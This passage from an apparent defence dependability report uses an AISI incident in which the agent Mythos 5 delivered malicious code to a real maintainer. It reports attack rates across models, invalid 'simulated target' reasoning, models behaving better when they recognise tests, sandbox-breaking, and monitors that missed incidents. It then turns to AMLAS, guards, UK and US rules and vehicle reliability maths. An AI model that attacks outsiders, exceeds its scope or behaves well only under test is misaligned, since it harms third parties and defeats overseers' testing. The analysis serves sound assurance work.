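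On long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The AISI team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI system imitated the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed.

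With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure formula, this gives 95% confidence that it would do so at least 88% of the time. The team also tried adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK". This direct order worked much better than information about the target, but Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs (12%).

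The team also questioned the model at the same point in the task. With more than about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour, although only three did when the question was whether the maintainer was real. The answers here were a poor guide to behaviour, so an assessor who asks an agent what it would do instead of running a trial would save much effort but could be misled.

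Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons when it argued that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers use these too. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had too little information about the training to confirm this.

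### When a completed task is a failure

If the attack had succeeded, the agent might have retrieved the data, and a conventional reliability record might have counted that as a success. Similarly, a logistics agent that forged an officer's approval for spares would improve the fleet's availability. A dependability case for an agent therefore has to count the use of forbidden methods as a failure, even when the user gets the result they wanted. Its risk register also needs an entry for harmful actions that the agent chooses itself, without any component fault or enemy involvement.

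The operational profile has to include tasks that the agent cannot complete within the rules. Suppose 2% of supply requests are like this, and an agent breaks the rules on 70% of them, as Mythos 5 did with the faulty instructions. It would then break the rules on 1.4% of all requests. A trial that used only requests the agent could fulfil within the rules might never reveal the problem.

The runs also affected each other. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. To keep trials independent, testers would have to remove everything one agent leaves behind before starting the next trial. In service, one agent's misconduct could spread to others in the same way.

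### A trial that the component can recognise

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was a one-off by running eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, two to five times each. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
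|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 did not attempt an attack in any of 500 runs, so the zero-failure formula would put its attack rate below 0.6%. But its reasoning for not attacking was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where an attack was easier.

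Another reason to doubt Opus 5.5's clean record is that Anthropic's newer models often wrote that they might be in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed.

The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a sandbox (a computing environment meant to be sealed off) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that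 it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Vehicle trials can also be unrepresentative, for example when they are too short to show corrosion. Engineers can list the differences between a test bench and a desert and allow for them, and a gearbox cannot detect that it is being tested. But if an agent behaves better because it recognises a test, its results can mislead even when the tasks and conditions closely match those in service.

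Suppose an agent completes 299 trials without misconduct. This would normally give 95% confidence that its misconduct rate is below 1%. But if the agent recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper limit on its misconduct rate rises to about 10%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 3,000 trials. If the agent recognises every trial, no number of trials is enough. The assessor also can't know what share of the trials the agent recognised, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

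This evidence concerns general-purpose agents and does not show that a narrow perception model can recognise a trial. The detector on a mine-hunting drone does not plan long tasks or read instructions about what is in scope. Its trials may still be unrepresentative, usually because of distribution shift.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A defender of the trial results could argue that a model may voice suspicion without acting on it. GPT-6 Astra's runs give this some support. It said its software tools were returning fabricated results in 89% of runs, yet it attempted a delivery in 32%. At least 21% of runs must have included both the statement and an attempted delivery, because only 11% lacked the statement.

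However, GPT-6 Astra suspected that its surroundings were fake, which is different from suspecting that someone is checking its conduct. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack because it concludes that nobody will be hurt, so its trials would overstate the danger in service. Trials would understate the danger for a model that suspects a test of its conduct, because it may behave better than usual. In the replays of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack.

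Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they suspect they are being tested, instead of relying on what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses the results. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, there were signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

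Recognition could explain the whole improvement from 39% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 92% of the scenarios as tests and behaved well in all of them. This assumes it was no better than Mythos 5 in the remaining scenarios. The 43% figure is much lower, but it doesn't rule this out because it comes from different tests and counts only recognition that shaped a choice. Some of the improvement may well be real, but assessors would need to know how much before giving the trials full weight in a dependability case.

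### Evidence that could close the gap

Testers could measure the effect directly by giving an agent the same tasks with and without hints that it is being tested, and comparing its conduct. Because misconduct is rare, they would need about 750 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%. They would also have to make the tasks without hints seem real, which is becoming harder. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model so often treated its surroundings as simulated.

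They should also test the opposite mistake, in which an agent treats real work as a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that models thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Armed forces often rehearse an operation before carrying it out, so a planning agent might see nearly identical instructions for the rehearsal and the real operation.

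In-service records avoid some of these problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier Mythos model's most worrying behaviour appeared only once Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. The institute recommends releasing agents in stages, monitoring them live and repeatedly renewing their authorisation. This is close to progressive assurance, but more of the evidence comes after people have started to depend on the system.

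Service records are useful only if someone finds the failures in them. Anthropic's first search of its records, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases because it left out some of the relevant tests. A later search of about 481 million found all four and no others of similar severity. Reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough to find failures. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. An alert about unusual data leaving AISI's systems exposed the July attack without relying on the agent's explanation.

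Another approach is to rely less on the agent's behaviour. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An army could similarly let a logistics agent draft orders but have the purchasing system reject any order without an officer's approval. The claim that the agent cannot buy anything by itself would then rest mainly on the purchasing system, which engineers can test by conventional methods and which works the same way whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested. But orders would have to wait for the officer, who might become complacent, as the operator in Tempe did.

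## Assurance methods and defence rules written for AI

A purchasing system that rejects unapproved orders lets an army use an AI agent without fully trusting the agent. Researchers and governments have also developed more general ways to justify confidence in AI. They designed these methods mainly to address safety, ethics or mission performance, so the writer of a dependability case has to work out which parts of the case each one can supply.

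### From a car's hazards to a detector's tests

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a single learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a road-sign detector for a self-driving car.

Training data largely replace a learned component's specification, so AMLAS adds checks on the data and the training. Engineers work through its six stages alongside development, completing the template argument it provides for each stage with details of their component.

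Engineers have to translate safety requirements for the whole car into requirements for an object detector, which only draws boxes around objects and labels them. One requirement might be that the car must stop at stop signs. Suppose the car travels at 30 mph, reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s². It covers about 13 metres before it starts braking and another 30 metres before it stops, so the detector has to recognise the sign from at least 43 metres away, which engineers can test.

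The stages below come from AMLAS, and the stop-sign details are only illustrative.

| Stage | Task | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Define the component's role, its surroundings and the hazards | The car must stop at stop signs on the roads it may use |
| 2. Requirements | Turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the model | Recognise stop signs from 43 metres, and place them correctly |
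| 3. Data | Specify and check the data for training and testing | Pictures from that distance, including rain, dusk and overgrown signs |
| 4. Learning | Justify the choice of model and how it was trained | Explain why a network fast enough for the car is also accurate enough |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on inputs that were not in the training data | Count missed signs separately for each condition |
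| 6. Deployment | Show that the component still meets the requirements inside the whole system | Check that the car remembers the sign until it has stopped |

The last check matters because the car in the example stores detected objects in a database of limited size, which has to merge or discard some of them. Even if the detector passed every test on stored pictures, the car could still drive through a stop sign that the database had discarded. Uber's software failed in a similar way in Tempe when it detected Elaine Herzberg but discarded her earlier positions.

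Engineers may also have to return to an earlier stage. If verification shows that the detector misses signs at dusk, they can tighten the requirements, collect more pictures taken at dusk and retrain it.

AMLAS supplies the branch of a dependability case's argument that connects a requirement for the vehicle to test results for a network, which is otherwise hard to write. Its stages could also form much of the evidence framework. But Paterson and colleagues distinguish assuring safety from claiming reliability or performance, because safety depends on the system, its surroundings and its hazards. The difference is smaller than this suggests, since a reliability claim also applies only under stated conditions. Engineers could feed mission requirements into the first stage along with the safety requirements.

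Those mission requirements can be very strict. Suppose a driverless truck may lose no more than one mission in 50 to a falsely detected stop sign, and that a needless stop ends the mission because nobody is aboard to restart the truck. If each mission is 500 km, the truck averages 40 km/h and its camera takes ten pictures a second, 50 missions produce 22.5 million pictures. The detector could raise no more than one false alarm in all of them. Engineers would probably do better to make the truck wait for several detections in a row before stopping, but then it would need to recognise real signs from further away.

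AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment, not language models. Retraining a model reopens at least the last four AMLAS stages, which would be a heavy burden for a navy that updates its models every six days. Templates reduce the work, although Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, has a complete public AMLAS case but runs only in a simulator.

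### Licences for tested conditions

Tate proposed evidence-based licensure as a way to decide where autonomous systems may operate. A certifying authority would license a system only within limits identified during testing, and could widen those limits as evidence accumulated.

Some licences would cover a particular combination of people and machine. Tate compares this to driving, where a car's roadworthiness certificate does not cover off-road military operations and a car driver's licence does not cover motorcycles. If Uber had held a licence for a test car with two people aboard, it would have needed a new one before removing the second person.

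The number of conditions to test grows quickly. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day or night, and new or experienced operators make 36 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle completes at least 90% of its missions in each combination, testers would need 29 missions without a failure in each, or 1,044 in all. For 99% reliability, the total is 10,764. A practical licence therefore has to cover some combinations that nobody has tested much.

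Tate proposes recording why the system acted as well as what it did. He gives the example of a vehicle that has to avoid trees and lists five explanations for a collision, each of which would leave different evidence and require a different repair.

| Why the vehicle hit the tree | What its records might show | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| It did not see the tree | No object at that position | Move or add a sensor |
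| It did not recognise the tree | An object labelled "tall grass" | Retrain the detector |
| It did not understand that trees are impassable | A tree, and a route straight through it | Correct the planning rules |
| It planned the wrong path | A tree, and a route that passes too close | Improve the route planner |
| It chose to hit the tree to avoid something worse | A comparison with another collision | Perhaps none |

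A conventional failure record might count all five as the same collision. Separating them would improve the risk register, because each cause could have its own entry and treatment. It would also help engineers judge how the vehicle will behave in untested conditions. A vehicle that avoids oaks because it detects solid trunks will probably avoid pines too, but one that has learned to follow tyre tracks between the trees may do equally well in trials and still hit trees where there are no tracks.

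This works only if the records show the real reasons. A vehicle with separate programs for detecting objects and planning routes can store the output of each. If a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, it may never label anything as a tree. A language-model agent writes out its reasoning, but that reasoning may not be why it acted. Mythos 5, for example, used invalid arguments to conclude that the person it was attacking was simulated.

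*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Tate and others, describes a related problem with test results. They come from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. They support a claim about the system in service only as far as the version, conditions, sampled points and measures match real use. AI agents weaken several of these matches at once.

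The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends "cognitive instrumentation" and "task-based certifications", both close to Tate's proposal. Tate also wanted to remove the divisions between development tests, operational tests, acceptance tests and reassessment in service. He expected this to be a major cultural and organisational challenge, and the department still has separate guidance for developmental and operational testing.

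A licence would define precisely the usage that a dependability case's claims cover. The Guardsman radars needed such a definition because their regulation boards failed only when the radars drew power from vehicles. Widening the licence in planned steps would also be a form of progressive assurance. However, a narrow licence reduces availability, and the usual formula leaves out this loss. Suppose a truck is mechanically ready 99% of the time but is licensed only for dry daylight. If half of all hours are light and 80% are dry, it is ready for only about 40% of the times when a commander might need it.

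### Guards around the AI

Some dependability specialists would rather not depend on the AI component at all. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding it with simpler systems that limit the damage it can do. The paper uses "dependability" broadly, to include safety and security.

Bloomfield and Rushby reserve the word "assurance" for claims that failures are very rare, such as no more than one harmful failure in a million demands. For critical computer-controlled systems, the usual limit is below one in a billion. Tests alone cannot establish rates this low, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its internal workings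 in detail.

They therefore expect the AI component to fail sometimes and want something else to catch the failure. For example, a learned planner could propose a path, and a conventional program could block any path on which the truck could not stop within the clear distance ahead. Since before modern AI, engineers have used similar methods for bought-in software whose quality they could not verify. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety and AI, covers both conventional safety functions that control AI equipment and AI inside safety functions.

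Pairing an AI component with a guard appears to greatly reduce the testing needed. Under the zero-failure formula, it takes about three million trials to show with 95% confidence that a single component fails less than once in a million demands. If the AI component fails at most once in 1,000 demands and the guard misses at most one in 1,000 of those failures, the combined failure rate is also at most one in a million. Each of those two figures takes only 2,995 trials to demonstrate with 95% confidence, but the combined confidence is about 90% because either result could be wrong.

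But engineers must test the guard in situations where the AI component has failed, because it is needed only then. Waiting for 2,995 natural failures would take about three million demands, so it saves no testing. Engineers have to create the failures artificially or use a guard simple enough to verify by design analysis. Conventional guards are attractive mainly because they allow the second option.

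A weakness shared by the AI component and its guard also raises their combined failure rate. If low sun causes 10% of the AI component's failures and also blinds the guard, the combined rate rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000. More trials under an overcast sky would not reveal this.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards need AI themselves. A conventional program can calculate a stopping distance, but it may need a learned detector to identify a person in the road. They suggest using different kinds of sensor and model, dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined sets, and guarding the AI-based guards with simpler ones. The last guard in the chain should be one that engineers can assure conventionally.

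Bloomfield and Rushby call the opposing approach the "trustworthiness" perspective. It aims to justify confidence in the AI component itself through careful training, analysis and testing, much as AMLAS does. There are two arguments for it. A guard can prevent some harm but cannot drive the truck, so the project still needs evidence that the AI component does its job. A guard with learned perception also needs the same kind of evidence as the component it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives and describe a spectrum between them, on which a project chooses how much credit to give the AI component.

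That choice should depend on the claim. The utility vehicle's customer accepts about one mission failure in 12, and 19 duty cycles without a failure would demonstrate this with 80% confidence. At that level, representative trials can provide strong evidence even if nobody understands the vehicle's network. A claim that the same network almost never drives into people is much harder to test. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument therefore applies more strongly to the safety case than to a reliability and availability case.

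A guard can even make the dependability case worse. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that comes to a halt. This can count as a success in the safety case, but the passengers have not arrived. A guard that stops a supply truck whenever it is uncertain could cause many missions to fail, and in an area under fire a stationary truck may not be safe either. Uber added its one-second braking delay to avoid needless stops of this kind. The risk register needs entries for both the guard's needless interventions and the dangers it misses.

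### The rules in the UK and the US

The main British rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. The ministry calls this directive its ["principal policy framework"](UK Ministry of Defence) for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

The latest public version dates from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but there appears to be no published replacement. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) treats it as current. According to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a second part with a toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public.

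The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It implements the department's broader testing policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Both took effect on 9 December 2024 and are presumably still in force.

| | UK directive | US manual |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly all defence projects that use AI, including language models | Mainly models trained on labelled examples; excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning |
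| Test data | A separate team verifies the model on its own data | Testers keep an independent set of data that developers never see |
| Updates | Teams must test both old and new behaviour | Test plans must identify the retesting needed after training |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Teams must demonstrate safe behaviour outside the intended conditions | Test plans must cover conditions that could push the system beyond its limits |
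| In service | Teams must monitor both the AI's performance and its surroundings | Programmes need a monitoring plan and criteria for further tests |

The British directive and the American manual differ greatly in what they cover. The directive lists logistics planning among its examples, so it would cover an agent that orders spare parts. The manual would not cover an agent built on a language model, or a truck that learned to drive by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The Pentagon intends to extend the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

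For the models it does cover, the American manual is more specific about data. The independent test set must contain no examples from the developers' sets and must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Testers should also expand it over time, which would make it harder for developers to fit their models to a fixed set. The manual also requires testers to consider whether converting or compressing a model to run on the equipment's own computer has changed it. This risk applies to the Navy's mine-hunting drones.

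The British directive requires old behaviour to be tested again after an update, partly to catch forgetting, the loss of previously learned behaviour. It sets no limit on negative flips (new errors on cases the old version got right), so each project has to set its own.

### Who accepts the risk

Under the British directive, risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires each project to rate the ethical risk that remains once safeguards are working. The rating determines who approves the project. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to a minister. Major risks go to senior defence committees, and lower ones to the part of the ministry running the project.

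Each main part of the ministry must also have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When AI passes from development into use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This resembles an in-service manager taking over an R&M case, and the two handovers could take place together.

However, ethical risk is a poor guide to dependability. A truck that stops whenever it detects a shadow may harm nobody directly and so receive a low risk rating, even though it rarely delivers its supplies. Senior officials might then never learn of its most serious problem. A project would need a separate rule for deciding who can accept poor reliability.

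The American manual gives programme managers and test organisations detailed duties, including identifying risks to users and operations and measuring them where possible. It does not name an official who accepts the remaining risk. That decision presumably belongs to those who approve the equipment's purchase and use under other rules. A dependability case should name them, because a test report can describe a risk that nobody has agreed to accept.

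### What the rules do about reliability

JSP 936 defines dependability as how far a user can rely on a system's "safe, secure and correct operation" in a given context. This is wider than the definition IEC 62741 uses because it includes safety and security, but availability is less prominent and spares are not included.

Reliability is one of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI. Teams must set performance targets for the intended conditions and show that the system meets them, with confidence that matches the consequences of failure. The directive describes maintainability as how easily people can correct errors in the software and update it when its surroundings change. This fits retraining much better than the definition of maintenance used for the utility vehicle, which is a return to a fixed standard.

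The directive addresses reliability and maintainability (R&M) only briefly and devotes much more space to ethics, law, governance and the development process. It provides no scale for dependability and no measure equivalent to missions between failures, so a project would have to take these from its R&M case.

One permitted argument is that AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. For a driverless truck, this argument requires a record of how often human drivers fail. The utility vehicle's reliability figures exclude human error, so they cannot be used for this. An army that wants to make the comparison later should start recording drivers' mistakes now.

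The ministry also recognises "assurance risk", which comes from the difficulty of assuring AI. For example, requirements may be imprecise or individual outputs impossible to predict. IEC has a similar category for requirements that a system may meet but that nobody can show it meets. The directive explicitly bars projects from using AI if assurance risk is too high. Without this rule, a project might treat missing evidence as paperwork to finish later.

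American operational tests assess a system's "suitability", which traditionally includes reliability, availability and maintainability. The manual keeps this term, but most of what it adds for AI concerns data, safety, security, ethics and how people work with the system. The measures it lists for models are accuracy, precision (the share of a model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the model finds).

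These measures do not translate directly into mission reliability. Suppose a mine detector finds 95% of mines and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless objects. When half of the test objects are mines, 95% of its alarms are correct, but when only one object in 100 is a mine, about 16% are correct and sailors waste most of their checks. The British directive allows developers to include extra examples of rare objects, so engineers may have to reweight results before using them in a dependability case.

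Neither set of rules requires a dependability case of the kind IEC describes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the Pentagon's needs, offers a possible structure. It organises evidence, from training data records to security test results, around explicit claims, and continues to do so after the system enters service. Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles' safety cases, adds indicators that a claim may no longer be true. Missions lost because the system stopped needlessly would be a useful indicator for a dependability case.

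### From policy to contracts

A policy requirement has little effect on a supplier until it appears in a contract. In 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence described its directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Since then, its Defence AI Centre has produced templates for describing models and assessing their risks. The law firm Burges Salmon calls a handbook from the centre an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence.

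Testing has advanced too. According to CSIS, the ministry's AI Model Arena evaluates models in realistic missions and against adversaries. But the arena has not been made permanent, and no defined process feeds its results into monitoring after purchase. An engineer could therefore have good evidence about the model the ministry bought but little about the version in use a year later.

CSIS also found that the directive's requirements for monitoring and continued assurance had not yet become concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard intellectual property conditions date from when it mainly bought hardware and do not cover training data or model parameters. Without access to these, the ministry may be unable to retrain a model itself or investigate why an update has made it worse.

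In April 2026 the ministry opened a purchasing route for software and AI that is meant to take three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years. Three months leaves little time to negotiate data rights or build a test set for each operating condition, so the ministry would need standard terms ready in advance.

The reliability and maintainability (R&M) manual already links evidence to payment milestones. A contract for a learned component could similarly withhold payment for each retrained model until the supplier shows which cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

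## The utility vehicle again, with a learned driving system

A contract can withhold payment for a retrained model only if someone has already specified what the model must achieve. For the 1-tonne utility vehicle, this means adding a driving system to the customer's requirements and redoing the calculations. The system steers, brakes and picks a path using a network trained on camera images and lidar data. A soldier stays aboard to supervise it and make the permitted 30-minute repairs, so the customer's figures for the rest of the vehicle still apply. No army appears to have published a case like this, so all the figures for the driving system are illustrative.

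### Which driving errors count

The vehicle's existing definitions of failure would exclude many of the new failures. The MoD's *The Case for R&M* discounts failures that result from accidents or human error. If the driving system steered into a ditch, the contractor could call it an accident. If the system handed control to the soldier a second earlier, the contractor could blame the soldier. The customer therefore needs to state that wrong driving decisions and handovers that come too late count as mission failures.

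Some failures would also need no repair. If the software labels a dust cloud as a wall and the vehicle stops for too long, the mission has failed, but the vehicle needs no maintenance. The stop would not count as a basic failure or appear in workshop records, so engineers would have to look for such stops in the driving system's log.

### From 11.4 missions to 8.5

Suppose the driving system has a 97% chance of getting through a duty cycle without causing a mission failure. The vehicle needs its automotive system, its role equipment and its driving system all to work, so its chance of completing the duty cycle is

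0.935 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.889

The whole vehicle's reliability falls from 91.63% to 88.9%, or from 11.4 to 8.5 missions between failures. Over its life of 480 duty cycles, the vehicle would have about 57 mission failures instead of 42.

Part of this drop comes from counting driving errors, which the 91.63% figure excludes. If human drivers also lose 3% of missions, the new vehicle completes just as many as the old one.

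The customer could instead insist on 91.63% for the whole vehicle. With the role equipment still at 98%, the automotive system would then have to average 27 missions between failures rather than 15. Making up for the driving system's failures this way would be very expensive, so the customer should decide early whether to accept lower reliability in a self-driving version.

Civilian test cars give a rough idea of whether 97% is plausible. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Zoox had 0.593. At those rates, the chance of completing a 500 km duty cycle without a disengagement is 97.5% for Waymo and 83% for Zoox. The cars are now several generations old, they drove on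 public roads, and a disengagement need not end a mission, so the figures show only that 97% is not absurd.

Pan and colleagues also cast doubt on the constant failure rate assumed in these calculations. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as random arrivals would. If arrivals were assumed to be random, the data gave weak evidence that the cars were improving by about 2% a month. After allowing for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish this trend from no change.

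### Fifty-three duty cycles, and then retraining

Demonstrating the required 97% reliability with 80% confidence takes 53 duty cycles without a driving failure, by the formula used for the whole vehicle. That is 26,500 km, or 106 days if one vehicle runs continuously. To have an 80% chance of passing this test, the driving system would have to be about 99.6% reliable, which means failing about a seventh as often as the requirement allows.

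The driving system needs its own requirement and its own trial. The requirement for the whole vehicle is now lower, so the vehicle trial shrinks from 19 duty cycles to 14, and 14 duty cycles without a failure would show only that the driving system is at least 89% reliable.

If the supplier retrained the network every three months, a trial with one vehicle would not finish before the next version arrived. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), data from earlier versions of a learned component are probably unusable, because nobody can explain how the models work.

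Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini are less strict. Their 2022 paper, *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, shows when experience with an old version can support a claim about a new one. The assessor has to believe, with some probability *φ*, that the new version is no worse than the old, however good the old one really is. In their example, a system gains an independent safety monitor, so barring design mistakes, every dangerous failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one.

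In the best case, the old version has an unlimited record without failures. After *n* further duty cycles without a failure, the lowest justifiable odds that the new version meets its requirement are then

*φ*/(1 − *φ*) × ((1 − *ε*)/(1 − *p*))ⁿ

Here *p* is the highest acceptable failure probability, 0.03, and *ε* is a stricter engineering goal, say 0.003. An assessor who puts *φ* at 0.7 starts with odds of 7 to 3 and needs 20 duty cycles to reach 4 to 1, or 80% confidence, compared with 53 for the trial. If she puts *φ* at 0.8, she already has odds of 4 to 1 and needs no further duty cycles. Her confidence is only loosely comparable with the trial's, because hers includes her prior beliefs.

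A high *φ* is hard to justify for a retrained network. Each negative flip is a failure the old version did not have, so the new version's failures are not a subset of the old one's. Even the safety monitor may not justify a high *φ* when the claim is about completing missions, because it can stop the vehicle needlessly. The best source for *φ* would be a record of past updates. If three updates in ten had made the driving worse, a *φ* of 0.7 would be reasonable.

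Suppliers may be able to improve that record. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Fujitsu on a model trained on images of cars. The team suppressed regression for one chosen class by changing what the repair method optimised. A customer could ask for the same protection for pedestrians, though this would not protect the other classes.

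*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the old version's estimated reliability is too optimistic to serve as a cautious starting estimate for the new version, even if the new version is certain to be better.

A small example shows why. An assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the old version fails on half its missions, and a 90% chance that it never fails. If she applies the same belief to the new version, ten successful missions almost rule out the bad case, and she expects a failure rate of about 0.005%. But the improvement may only have reduced the failure rate in the bad case from half of missions to a tenth. Ten successes are much weaker evidence against this lower rate, so the expected failure rate is about 0.37%, some 70 times higher.

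### Dust on one mission in five

The vehicle's mechanical parts can probably cope with dust. According to the MoD, most failures of its medium and heavy wheeled vehicles came from the weight of extra armour or from terrain beyond the design limits, not from heat or dust. A driving system may be much more sensitive to dust.

*Autoware in Construction* (2026) tested lidar on construction vehicles' terrain and found that dense dust nearby can dominate the lidar data when the sensor keeps only the strongest echo. Dust also affected cameras in *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025). Researchers drove a pickup truck past the cameras to raise dust, and the software labelled the scene less accurately as dusty images replaced clear ones.

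Say that one duty cycle in five is dusty, and that the driving system is 99.5% reliable in clear air and 87% reliable in dust. Its overall reliability is

0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.87 = 0.97

If the army holds the 53-cycle trial in clear air, this system has a 77% chance of passing. A trial with the normal mix of conditions would include about 11 dusty duty cycles. Demonstrating the 87% reliability in dust separately, with 80% confidence, takes only 12 dusty cycles, but demonstrating the 99.5% reliability in clear air takes 322 clear ones, or 161,000 km. Testing in dust is therefore cheaper and more informative.

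Now the army moves to a theatre where 60% of duty cycles are dusty. The driving system's reliability falls to 92% with no change to the software. The whole vehicle's reliability falls to 84.3%, or 5.9 missions between failures, even if the mechanical parts are as reliable as before.

The contractor might add a second perception channel, so that the vehicle can drive using either its camera or its lidar. If each channel fails on 3% of duty cycles and they fail independently, both will fail on 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. But they share the dust, so the sum has to take clear and dusty duty cycles separately:

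0.8 × 0.005² + 0.2 × 0.13² = 0.0034

Both channels fail on 0.34% of duty cycles, almost four times the independent estimate of 0.09%, which is the square of the average failure rate. The difference of 0.25 percentage points is the variance of the failure rate across conditions. A second channel helps least when the first channel's failures are concentrated in one kind of weather.

Even 0.34% assumes that the channels fail independently within dust. If the thickest clouds always make both fail, the figure could be as high as 3%, at which point the second channel would provide no benefit. When all parts must work, shared causes of failure instead improve overall reliability. If the driving system and the brakes tend to fail on the same dirty missions, fewer missions fail, and the whole vehicle's reliability is slightly higher than 88.9%.

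Software engineers met this problem long before machine learning. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which separately written programs for the same task failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault.

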